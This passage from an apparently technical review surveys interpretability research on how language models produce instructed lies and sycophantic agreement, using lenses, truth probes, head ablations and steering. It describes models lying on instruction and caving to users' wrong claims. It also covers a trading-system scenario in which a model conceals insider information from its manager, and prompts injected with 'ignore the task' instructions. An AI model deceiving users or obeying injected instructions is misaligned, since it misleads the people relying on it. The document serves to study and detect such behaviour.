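The vector $b_l$ stands in for the average contribution of the later layers. The matrix $A_l$ translates from the format used at layer $l$ to the format used by the output step. This is needed because the same feature can lie along different directions in different layers. Researchers fit both by making the lens's prediction at each layer as close as possible to the model's final output on ordinary text. They do not have to label any statements as true or false.

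The tuned lens is less biased than the logit lens and predicts the final output much better. It also seems to rely on much the same information as the model. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, removing the directions that mattered most to the tuned lens at layer 18 generally also had the largest effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The tuned lens let the researchers repeat the wrong-label experiment on BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models, where the logit lens is unreliable. On a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy with wrongly labelled examples again peaked partway through the layers and then fell to chance. The pattern that Halawi and colleagues found was therefore not just an artefact of the logit lens.

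The same study used these trajectories to detect altered prompts. The researchers altered each prompt by adding an instruction to ignore the task and print a particular wrong answer. On one set of yes-or-no questions, this cut the accuracy of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model from 67.1% to zero. They measured detection with the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random altered prompt higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The tuned-lens detector scored close to 1.0 on five of nine tasks. A simpler method that used the activations at one middle layer did equally well on all five, so detection did not depend on following the answer through the layers. Both methods flagged unusual prompts without testing whether the model's answer was false.

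Deng shows that training a tuned lens to match the final output can hide an intermediate answer. The middle layers appeared to lean less towards the wrong answer when the lens was trained on material like the test prompts, but the lean reappeared with a lens trained on general text. The first lens had evidently learned to predict the late correction. A tuned lens trained on lies could hide a late override in the same way, by showing the false answer at layers where the true one still led.

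The uncorrected lens can also err in the opposite direction. For a Llama model, Deng measured a mid-layer lean of 0.72 with the logit lens, but only 0.023 by copying the states into a neutral prompt. Researchers who compare model families using only the logit lens could therefore mistake a difference in format for a difference in mechanism. The lens can also be implemented incorrectly. The first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells* rescaled the last layer's state twice, and the corrected version checks that the lens reproduces the model's actual output at that layer.

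Neither lens reveals much about the earliest layers, and neither shows a candidate answer there. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the logit lens's top predictions in these layers are mostly uncommon words, probably because the predictions are almost random and uncommon words far outnumber common ones. The tuned lens mostly returns very common words instead.

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, shows which words a state tends to make the model say at some point, not just next. It does not try to match the final output. Anthropic researchers introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measure how a small change to the state at one layer would affect the final state at the same position and all later ones, and average this effect over a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix $J_l$, and the lens computes $U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l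 h_l)$. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the readings included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the reply.

This method could help find a true answer that a model holds but is not about to give. But its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they switch to showing the next word. It also works on single tokens, so it may miss a name that the model splits into several pieces.

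A low lens reading for the true answer is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Lincroft and colleagues point out that information the model relies on later may never appear among the top-ranked words. Halawi and colleagues note that a probe can recover the correct answers from any layer where the lens can, but a probe may also recover answers that the lens cannot. When the true answer never ranks first, as in the sycophantic runs of Wang and colleagues, the model may still represent it in a form that the lens cannot read.

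## Whether probes still find the truth in a lying model

Researchers can check whether a lying model still represents the true answer by training a truth probe on honest runs, then applying it unchanged while the model lies. If the probe still marks "Canberra" as true, the model has kept the knowledge and its belief hasn't changed.

Finding the truth with a probe in a lying model does not establish a late override, because the model also keeps the knowledge when the change to its computation is deeper. The lens or the swaps are still needed to tell the two apart.

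A probe's failure is harder to interpret. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 95% of statements in honest runs. In lying runs, its accuracy might stay near 95%, fall to about 50%, or drop to 5%, meaning it now marks the lies as true. A score of 5% could mean that the model now represents "Sydney" as true. It could also mean that the probe learned to track the model's output, as Kumarappan and Mujoo's probe did, or the answer the user expects, rather than truth. A score of 50% may only mean that the model now stores the truth along a different direction.

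### From one direction to two

Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* described truth as a single direction in activation space. But Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes trained on affirmative statements could fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained this failure with a second direction. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, reuse their model, which approximates the activation for a statement as

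$$\hat{x} = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction $t_G$ represents truth in general, while $t_P$ represents a part of the truth signal that reverses under negation.

True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along $t_G + t_P$, and negated ones along $t_G - t_P$. If a probe learns $t_G + t_P$ from affirmative statements alone, its scores for true and false negated statements differ by an amount proportional to $|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$. When the two directions are equally long, the probe does no better than chance on negated statements, and when $t_P$ is longer, it scores false ones above true ones. Training on both kinds of statement isolates $t_G$ and solves the problem. A probe can thus fail or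 even reverse because of gaps in its training data, even if the model has not lied or lost any knowledge.

### Probes trained on the lie

Long and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as true or false under three prompts. The honest prompt described an honest assistant and asked for a correct assessment, the neutral prompt only asked for an assessment, and the lying prompt described a dishonest assistant that must always deceive and asked for an incorrect assessment. On simple affirmative statements, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% under the neutral prompt to 10% under the lying prompt, and Gemma's fell from 98% to 16%. The models followed the lying prompt less reliably on negated statements, where Llama still answered correctly 32% of the time and Gemma 44%.

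Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each prompt at each layer, using the state at the answer position to predict the answer that the prompt called for. Accuracy on topics left out of training peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma, whichever prompt they used. They infer a late override, in which the model preserves the facts and deception comes from "a late-stage change in token selection", though they acknowledge that probes cannot prove this causally.

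The probe results don't support that inference. Under the lying prompt, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth. Because there are only two labels, a probe that predicts one also predicts the other once its sign is flipped. The probe would be just as accurate whether the state at layer 14 contained only the fact that Tokyo is in Japan, only the planned answer "False", or both.

Long and colleagues also write as if a single probe worked under all three prompts, although they fitted a new one for each. A shared probe would have been evidence against a late override. To predict the required answer every time, it would have to output "True" for the Tokyo statement under the honest prompt and "False" under the lying one, so the lie would already be present halfway through the network.

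In a second analysis, Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break each activation into features, then averaged the features over a dataset for each prompt and compared the averages. In Llama, the honest and lying prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16 and were farthest apart at layer 16. In Gemma, the distance peaked at layer 21. The honest and neutral prompts stayed close together in every layer. The instruction to lie therefore has a large effect at the answer position by the middle of the network, which agrees with the attention-blocking experiment in *Can LLMs Lie?*.

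However, these averages are poorly suited to finding out when the answer itself changes. For example, a feature might be 1 for every statement the model treats as true and 0 for the rest. If half the statements are true, its average is 0.5 under the honest prompt, and it stays at 0.5 even if lying reverses the feature on every statement. The comparison mostly detects changes that all the statements share, such as a record of the instruction.

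The features that changed most may only record which prompt the model received. One at layer 16 was active almost only under the honest prompt, and one at layer 32 mainly under the lying prompt. Long and colleagues suggest that middle layers suppress the truth and late layers amplify the lie, but features that only recorded the prompt would change in the same way. The shifts show that the model has processed the instruction well before its last layers, but not whether the false answer has formed by then.

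### Taking a probe from an honest context into a dishonest one

Testing whether a model still represents the truth when it lies requires training a probe in one context and applying it in another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, did this with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They took yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied each answer in turn, and read the activation while the model processed the word "Yes" or "No". With no earlier conversation, they found a direction in the activations that cleanly separated the factual answers from the false ones.

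They then placed a short exchange before each question, in which the user announces that it is opposite day and the model gives two reversed answers. The announcement alone weakened the separation between true and false answers. After the two examples, the order had reversed, and false answers lay closer to the "factual" end than true ones. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99% to about 12%.

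Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction had tracked the answer the model treated as appropriate, which is normally the true one. So they fitted a new direction to examples from both contexts, all labelled by literal truth, and it gave consistent readings on opposite day too. This is better evidence that the knowledge survives than anything in the experiment by Long and colleagues. If the activations contained only the expected answer and a marker for opposite day, no single direction could recover the truth in both contexts, because a linear probe cannot reverse its reading of the expected answer whenever the marker is present.

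The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The readings for general facts stayed roughly the same, and the model still answered 95% of the general questions correctly. But on questions about the topic of the conversation, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero. The chakra conversation is stronger evidence than the consciousness one, because people disagree about the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?"

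The model does not seem to have lost the knowledge. When Lampinen and colleagues had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the probe readings shifted back and forth with the side being played. After the chakra conversation, the readings moved part of the way back when the model criticised its earlier replies in one further exchange. Stories presented as fiction had much less effect than conversations in which the model had apparently made the claims itself. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the changes to role-play. The model still answers most of the same questions correctly in a fresh conversation, so its belief hasn't changed in the strict sense.

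If a late override produces the false answer, a probe for truth should still read the true answer in the middle of the network. Lampinen and colleagues found that the reversal was visible as soon as the probe could read factuality reliably, around layers 24 to 26, and lasted through the later layers. But they supplied the answer before taking their reading, so they measured how the model represents an answer already given, which may differ from how it chooses one.

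### Whether one direction serves every lie

If a probe reverses in one conversation and holds in another, it may be measuring a single notion of truth poorly, or there may be several notions of truth to measure. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using definitions, empirical facts, logical statements, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one of these usually worked well on the others. Some also worked on existing tests in which models lie to achieve a goal, such as concealing insider trading.

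But these probes scored an AUROC of only about 0.55, close to guessing, on two other datasets. One contained sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions without any user opinion, then repeated them with a biography presenting the user as an expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. They paired each lie with the model's reply to the same question and biography when the user favoured its original answer.

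A probe trained on these pairs separated the lies almost perfectly. The model agrees with the user in both halves of a pair, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement. The activations must contain some sign that the model has departed from its earlier answer, one that a probe trained on plain facts misses. The factual probe's failure therefore doesn't mean that the activations lack information about the error. The failure also doesn't come only from questions the model couldn't answer, because the results were much the same when Ying and colleagues kept only questions it had originally answered correctly.

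In the other dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies. With these labels, a probe for literal truth would score near 0 and a probe for what the user expects would score near 1. The factual probes scored 0.55, which suggests that they follow neither consistently, perhaps because they mix the two.

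When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it performed well on every one. They conclude that models contain truth directions ranging from some that work everywhere to some that work for a single kind of statement. The name "truth direction" is questionable for the most general ones, because the joint probe had to treat a true statement as honest in most contexts and as a lie when the user expected falsehoods. It measures something like honesty in context, which could be useful in a lie detector, but it doesn't show whether the model still represents the literal truth.

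The same study explains why earlier researchers sometimes concluded that models have entirely separate notions of truth. They compared probes by the angle between their directions and often found them almost perpendicular. But activations vary along relatively few directions. In this model, fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions account for most of the variation, and differences between two probes in the other dimensions hardly affect their readings. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

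$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

For example, the two-dimensional probes $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, so they appear to point in nearly opposite directions. But if the data has a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, weighting each dimension by its variance gives a similarity of $(100 - 9)/(100 + 9)$, or about 0.83, and the probes will mostly agree. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. But it cannot predict how a probe will do on an unfamiliar kind of lie, because calculating it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

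Sycophantic lies seem to become more distinct from plain false statements when a base model is trained into a chat assistant. Probes trained on plain statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, a similar difference appeared only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. But the comparison doesn't show whether the change makes models more sycophantic or the reverse, and both could result from training that rewards agreement.

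Training a model to lie can cause a larger problem for probes. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors based on activations perform much worse on models trained this way.

### When the answer does not depend on the probe's signal

A probe can be accurate and still read something that plays little part in producing the answer. Ghosh (2026) reports such a case in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*. When Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models were asked to play a European scholar living in 1500, they judged 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500 to be true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes also shifted towards "true" on these claims, as they would if the persona changed what the model represents as true and the model answered accordingly.

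If the persona produces false answers by changing the model's truth directions, removing those directions should bring back most of the correct answers. Ghosh removed them, and the persona's effect shrank by only 0% to 13%. If a model accepted 5% of the falsehoods normally and 60% in the role, even the largest reduction would leave it accepting about 53%. A probe at the position of the answer correlated much more closely with what the model said, at 0.82 to 0.94, but it too accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The persona probably changes the probe's reading and the answer separately, which would explain why the two correlate even though one has little effect on the other.

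Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The model might also store the same information along other directions. Ying and colleagues trained a probe, removed its direction, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each separated true from false well across their datasets. McGrath and colleagues showed that later layers can also compensate for a removed signal. The removal test therefore shows that the models can give most of their false answers without these particular directions, but they may still use information about truth in other ways.

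Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that a model's answers can change a great deal while the probe's truth reading barely moves. They had Llama-3.3-70B play 15 characters, including Darwin. For each, they wrote false claims that the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, and false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. When prompted to take on a role, the model identified itself as the character every time. Truth readings for the claims the character would have believed rose slightly relative to the others, so the persona did affect the probe's readings, but the two groups stayed close together.

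Light fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers had a similarly small effect. It raised the claims that the characters believed by 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. The fine-tuned model stood by such a claim only 14% of the time when a user questioned it, and it often backed down while staying in character.

Sturgeon and colleagues read the probe at the end of each statement, before the model had to respond. They took their main readings from layer 56 because, in this model, the probe worked on text in chat format only in deeper layers and fell to chance in layers 24 to 30. The small movement therefore shows little about the middle of the network or the answer position. They also caution that the probe may measure how plausible or coherent a statement sounds instead of whether the model believes it. This could especially affect the scores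 for period beliefs, which are plausible falsehoods.

Steering tests whether a direction can influence an answer, even if the model doesn't need that direction to produce it. Ying and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B along various truth directions while it answered factual questions, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised it by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. The effects were close to zero when the model initially favoured the wrong answer, so the helpful directions mostly strengthened answers that were already right. A direction that works across many kinds of lie may therefore be useful for monitoring but of little use for correcting them.

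The effect of steering can also depend on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction just before the answer that pushed Gemma 3 towards "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, steering in the same direction made the model more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. The effect did not reverse in the conversation about consciousness.

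## Interventions that locate where a lie is produced

Lenses and probes only read a model's state, so finding which parts of the network a lie depends on requires an intervention. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) intervened on Llama-2-70B-chat, an older Meta model with 80 layers.

### Forty-six heads in an early model

Campbell and colleagues asked the model whether simple statements were true or false. They kept only statements that a smaller Llama model judged correctly with a probability above 85%, so ignorance was unlikely to explain a wrong answer. When told to lie, the model tended to put filler words before "True" but not before "False", which biased its first word towards "False". The researchers therefore wrote the start of the reply themselves, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". The model then answered correctly on scientific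 facts 96% of the time when told to be honest and 4% when told to lie. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must have used its knowledge to get so many answers wrong.

They then copied the outputs of attention heads from honest runs into lying ones, five layers at a time, at the last 25 tokens. Layers 19 to 23 had the largest effect, raising accuracy from 2% to 63%. The researchers repeated the copying for these layers, leaving out one of their 320 heads each time. Omitting a head lowered accuracy for only 46 of them, or 0.9% of all the heads in the model. Copying just those 46 raised accuracy to 83%, more than copying all 320 did, so some of the other heads may make the true answer less likely.

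The search used only 50 statements and one pair of prompts, but the same heads often worked in other settings. With a different pair of prompts, copying them brought accuracy to between 89% and 99% on all six topics. When the prompt asked for answers "in an inaccurate manner", accuracy reached only 30% to 53% with the same scripted opening.

Layers 19 to 23 are about a quarter of the way through the network, more than 50 layers before the output. Campbell and colleagues also measured how much each attention layer directly adds to the final margin between "True" and "False". Layers before 40 added little or nothing, and layers 45 to 75 added most of it. The heads that matter for the lie therefore act long before attention starts contributing directly to the answer. The measurement leaves out the MLPs, which might start contributing earlier.

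The patch alone does not show that the false answer forms in these layers, because the copied activations may just lack the instruction to lie. Probes provide that evidence. Some probes trained on honest runs stayed about 90% accurate on lying runs in the early and middle layers, but after about layer 23 the accuracy of many fell sharply, in some cases to 10%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first judges whether the statement is true and then reverses its judgement around layers 19 to 23. Alternatively, the probes may have learned to read the planned answer instead of the truth. In both cases, the lie has changed the activations by about layer 23, which fits a changed computation better than a late override.

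The 46 heads have most of their effect before the answer position. Copying them at the last token alone raised accuracy on scientific facts only from 4% to 9%. Copying them at the last five or ten tokens raised it to 35%, and copying them at the last 15 raised it to 70%. The scripted opening takes up about a dozen tokens, so the jump between 10 and 15 tokens probably comes partly from the marker that ends the user's message.

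### The tokens between question and reply

*Can LLMs Lie?* examined such markers, which are among the template tokens that separate the question from the reply. The researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about the capital of Australia and applied the logit lens at every position. At the question mark, late layers predicted "Canberra". At a template token soon after, their predictions varied between "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth". At the answer position, the model predicted "Melbourne".

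The study calls this rehearsal, and finds it in honest runs too. It is also unlikely to be the main source of the lie. An attention head in layer 13 sees other positions only as they stand after layer 12, so it cannot read a candidate that appears at a template token in layer 25. The interventions, averaged over 200 prompts, are more informative. They suggest the following sequence:

1. MLPs in roughly the first 15 of the 32 layers process information at the template tokens. When the researchers set their outputs to zero, the model often told the truth despite the instruction. The same change had little effect when the model was answering honestly.
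2. Around layer 10, the template tokens take in information about the subject of the question, here "Australia", and at layers 11 and 12 the instruction to lie.
3. Around layer 13, the answer position reads the result from the template tokens.

The researchers then searched for individual heads, first finding the one whose removal reduced lying most, then the one that reduced it most in combination with the first, and so on. They used questions that the model got wrong less than 10% of the time when honest and more than 90% of the time when lying. Setting 12 of the model's 1,024 heads to zero reduced lying to its ordinary error rate. The effect also appeared in longer replies. When asked for made-up answers about Jeff Bezos, the unmodified model described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads set to zero it described the founder of Amazon.

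These results place a necessary step of the lie in the middle of the network, but blocking the instruction there would also prevent a late override. A steering experiment offers some further evidence for a changed computation. Steering the activations in layers 10 to 15 towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, although the prompt still contained the instruction to lie. The later layers, which the researchers did not steer, then moved the activations even closer to those of true answers. If late layers used the instruction again to replace the truth, they should have moved the activations away from those of true answers.

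The location also varies between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same experiments pointed to layers 13 to 23 of 28, so the critical stage ends much closer to the output.

### Heads that register a user's mistake

Pandey asked whether sycophancy and lying depend on the same heads, using twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from five companies. The study gives each head $h$ an importance score:

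$$w_h = \left\lVert W_h\left(\bar v_h^{\,\text{false}} - \bar v_h^{\,\text{true}}\right)\right\rVert$$

Here $\bar v_h$ is the head's average output at the last token of the prompt, computed separately for prompts containing a false claim and prompts containing a true one. $W_h$ is the matrix that writes the head's output into the residual stream. The score is high if what the head writes differs greatly between false and true claims.

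Pandey ranked the heads separately for two tasks, using different facts for each. In one, the sycophancy task, a user states a belief and asks "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. For a model with $N$ heads, Pandey compared the top $\sqrt{N}$ from each ranking, which would share about one head by chance. For example, the two top-15 lists for Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, shared 13. Across the twelve models, the lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%.

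Pandey calls the second task "factual lying", but it doesn't require the model to lie. Both tasks compare false claims with true ones, so the shared heads may only be responding to errors. A more direct comparison uses prompts that instruct the model to assert a falsehood. In the seven models where Pandey tried this, the overlap with sycophancy ranged from 25% to 74%, with a median of 36%. This is well above chance but much lower than in the first comparison.

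The score also measures how strongly a head responds, not how much it affects the answer. Pandey measured that effect in three smaller models by patching one head at a time. In two of them, the two tasks shared 10 and 11 of their 15 most influential heads, but in Llama-3.1-8B they shared only 3. The evidence is stronger for the connections between heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on one task had a correlation of 0.993 with their effects on the other, and results were similar in Phi-4.

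Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed the model's accuracy at judging statements, which went from 69% to 70%. The model could still recognise false statements, but it rarely contradicted a user who made one.

Pandey concludes that models register the error and agree anyway. The experiment supports the first part but doesn't identify what causes the agreement. If the shared heads produced the override, silencing them should have made the model less sycophantic. They seem instead to carry a signal against the user's claim, and something else must outweigh that signal when the intact model agrees with a false claim. Pandey's statement that the same heads "drive agreement" is therefore hard to reconcile with the result in Gemma.

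Other models complicate this interpretation. Qwen3-8B agreed with every mistaken user in the test, and silencing its shared heads reduced agreement by 61 points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma. Its accuracy at judging statements was 50% both before and after, no better than guessing, so these scores cannot show that the model kept its knowledge.

Pandey removed 16 MLPs from Qwen2.5-72B one at a time, and the results give a hint of where an override might come from. Without the MLP in layer 70, the model's preference for agreeing fell by 1.72 logits, though the shared heads' signal hardly changed. That MLP may therefore help to produce agreement by a separate route. Removing the MLP in layer 62, 74 or 78 raised the preference by 2.2 to 4.7 logits. Some late layers evidently increase agreement while others reduce it, and the experiment does not trace how these effects combine.

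Pandey also looked for a late override with the logit lens. At each layer, the study measures how strongly the model favours its answer over the opposite one, then subtracts the average for prompts where the model gave in from the average for prompts where it didn't. A peak before the last layer is meant to show that the model reached the correct answer and then overrode it. The peak became less pronounced with model size:

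| Model | Peak difference | Layer of peak | Final difference | Excess of peak over final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.12 | 19 of 26 | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.60 | 30 of 32 | 3.49 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.86 | 80 of 80 | 1.86 | 0% |

Pandey suggests that false answers come from a distinct override in small models and from a process spread over many layers in large ones. But the comparison covers only three models, each from a different family, so the differences could come from something other than size.

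The measure also doesn't show that an override occurs in the small models. Suppose the margin in favour of the truth is +12 in the middle layers when the model resists and −8 when it gives in, a difference of 20. If the final margins are +5 and −4, the difference falls to 9. The peak difference is then 122% larger than the final one, although the true answer never led on the prompts where the model gave in. To identify an override, Pandey would have to report the margin for those prompts separately.

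### Separating the user's opinion from the answer

Heads that carry a user's opinion are easily confused with heads that carry the coming answer, because a probe could succeed on either kind. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), for example, found that probes could read sycophancy accurately from only a small group of heads in Gemma 3, mostly in the middle layers. Those heads could be carrying either the user's opinion or the coming answer.

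Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on its own but got wrong once a user had endorsed a wrong option. In a control run with no user opinion, they swapped the letters of two options so that the correct answer had a different letter. Copying states from a plain run, with neither the opinion nor the swap, into the control had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model begins to retrieve its answer. Copying them into the run with the opinion began to restore the correct answer around layer 12. So between layers 12 and 17, the answer position must hold information about the opinion that is not yet an answer.

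A small set of heads before layer 17 carried this information. Setting them to zero removed most of the sycophancy and only slightly reduced accuracy on plain questions. Eight of the top 10 heads were the same when the model had to write an answer instead of choosing a letter. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

Silencing these heads reduced sycophancy, whereas silencing Pandey's heads in Gemma-2-2B increased it. The two sets could have opposing roles, one bringing in the user's opinion and the other counteracting it, but confirming this would require testing both sets in the same model. Chen and colleagues' results fit a changed computation, because the user's opinion leads the model to retrieve the wrong answer.

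The mechanism was different when the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer. A separate set of heads suppressed the model's original correct answer and promoted a new one. This is closer to an override, but the model had given its original answer earlier in the conversation, so the heads were not necessarily suppressing an answer that had just formed.

### Whether a false answer is an attempt to mislead

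Finding the components that produce a false answer does not show why the model gives it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes four mistakes researchers can make when inferring deception from behaviour. Its experiments vary prompts instead of activations and use two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

A model's later report of a decision doesn't prove that it made the decision earlier. Shkolnikov told models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain its own secret choice. When later asked what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread over all ten options, but when the prompt had assigned them a secret choice, they gave it about 99.9% of the probability. Researchers who treat the later answer as evidence of the model's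 earlier belief could therefore mistake an answer made up when the question was asked for a lie.

A second mistake is to assume that a model always outputs the answer it computed as most likely. Language models often choose each token at random according to the probabilities they have computed, so they sometimes produce a less likely answer. In one test, Gemma and Qwen answered yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. The sampling settings allowed the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled replies was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

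If a model gives the true answer the highest score but random sampling picks a false one, no layer produced the lie. A researcher looking for a late override would be trying to explain something that happened after the last layer. Campbell and colleagues and Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the scores of the possible answers.

The third mistake is to assume that a model prefers a false answer because it would mislead someone. Shkolnikov adapted a well-known scenario in which a model plays a trading system that has bought shares after receiving inside information. A manager called Amy asks whether the information reached it before the public announcement. In one version Amy already knows, so a false answer cannot deceive her about the source. In the other she knows only what the model tells her. The study measures the preference for concealment as

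$$q = \frac{P(\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{deceptive}) + P(\text{truthful})}$$

With no money at stake, this preference was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy did not know. So the listener's knowledge affects the answer, which would not happen if the models simply favoured one word or made a random error. But the effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov phrased the question. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen with positively worded questions, but only 8 points in Gemma and 1 in Qwen with negatively worded ones.

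The result also does not prove that the models aimed to change Amy's beliefs. A follow-up varied how much she knew and whether she would read the report, but was inconclusive, partly because the models did not reliably register when she had partial knowledge. In another test, giving the trading system the goal of maximising returns made concealment more likely even when it would lose money, so the models were not simply pursuing the goal in the prompt. Shkolnikov treats that test as exploratory because the models did not reliably represent the payoffs either.

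The fourth mistake is to assume that a model invented a deceptive strategy when the strategy came from its prompt or training. Adding an explicit strategy for hiding the source raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 points in Qwen, compared with a prompt that gave only the goal and a reason to hide it. In most of the activation interventions, the prompt told the model to lie. Those experiments can show how a model carries out such an instruction, but not whether a model that lied without being told to would use the same heads.

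The internal change may not be specific to deception. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, tracked the direction from false to true statements in Llama-3.1-8B under honest and lying prompts. The directions under the two kinds of prompt were roughly parallel in the earlier layers, rotated apart from the middle layers onwards, and were nearly opposite by the later layers. The same happened with instructed sycophancy, and also when the model had to describe an object's position from another person's point of view, which changes "left" to "right" without any lying.

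The reversal in the last layers is expected, because the researchers kept only runs in which the model followed its instruction. If the final state represents the word "True" or "False", lying necessarily reverses that state's relation to the facts. The more informative result is that the directions start to separate in the middle of the network, as in the experiment by Campbell and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues also copied the average activations of selected heads from lying runs into honest ones. A few heads in the middle layers caused most of the change in the answer and most of the rotation, while the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The researchers do not conclude that the rotation causes the lie, since the same heads could produce both.

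### When a successful intervention misleads

Redundancy can hide a component's role, especially in large models. When Pandey replaced the outputs of the 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages, sycophancy rose by only 3.5 points, which was indistinguishable from the effect of replacing random heads. But removing the sycophancy direction from the same model's residual stream raised sycophancy by 10.5 points. The direction evidently mattered, but other components may have compensated for the replaced heads, as in the Hydra effect. Searches like Campbell and colleagues' have the same problem, because leaving out one head may change nothing if another carries the same information.

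In the layer-by-layer tests in *Can LLMs Lie?*, another language model graded the replies, giving a convincing lie about 9 points, gibberish 3 and the truth 0. An intervention that damaged the model so badly that it produced gibberish would appear to make it much more honest. The researchers checked that zeroing the MLPs did bring back true answers. The result for the 12 heads is even less vulnerable to this problem, because it depends only on the probability of the correct answer, which general damage would normally lower.

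Heimersheim and Nanda's warning that interventions can damage a model also applies to true-or-false questions, where a confused model scores about 50%. When Campbell and colleagues intervened on 46 attention heads, accuracy on statements about inventions rose from 20% to 40%, which could mean that the model became partly honest or partly confused. Accuracy on scientific facts reached 83%, which guessing could not explain.

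If copying in an activation restores the correct answer, that does not prove the activation contained useful information. In *Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking*, Tai (2026) studied models that gave wrong answers to maths problems because of misleading material in the prompt. Tai replaced the state at one layer, for the first generated token, with either the state from a clean run of the same problem or random noise of similar size. In Llama-3-8B, with a misleading puzzle in the prompt, the clean state restored the right answer in 38% of 60 cases and noise in 47%. In Qwen2.5-7B, with misleading worked examples, the clean state restored it in 40% of 15 cases and noise in 53%.

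The samples are too small to show that noise works as well as a clean state, and the models were misled, not lying. In one setting, where Llama-3-8B was given misleading worked examples, the clean state worked in 63% of 30 cases and noise in only 23%. But the first two results show that an intervention can restore a correct answer just by disrupting whatever was producing the wrong one. Copying honest activations into a lying run might likewise work only because it blocks the instruction to lie.

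Campbell and colleagues also patched in the opposite direction, copying the 46 heads from lying runs into honest ones, and accuracy on scientific facts fell from 96% to 20%. Random disruption might make an honest model guess, but it would be unlikely to make it answer wrongly 80% of the time. The copied heads must therefore carry information that helps produce the lie. However, the same patch left accuracy at 71% with a prompt asking for answers "in a deceptive manner", so the evidence is weaker for some ways of asking for a lie.

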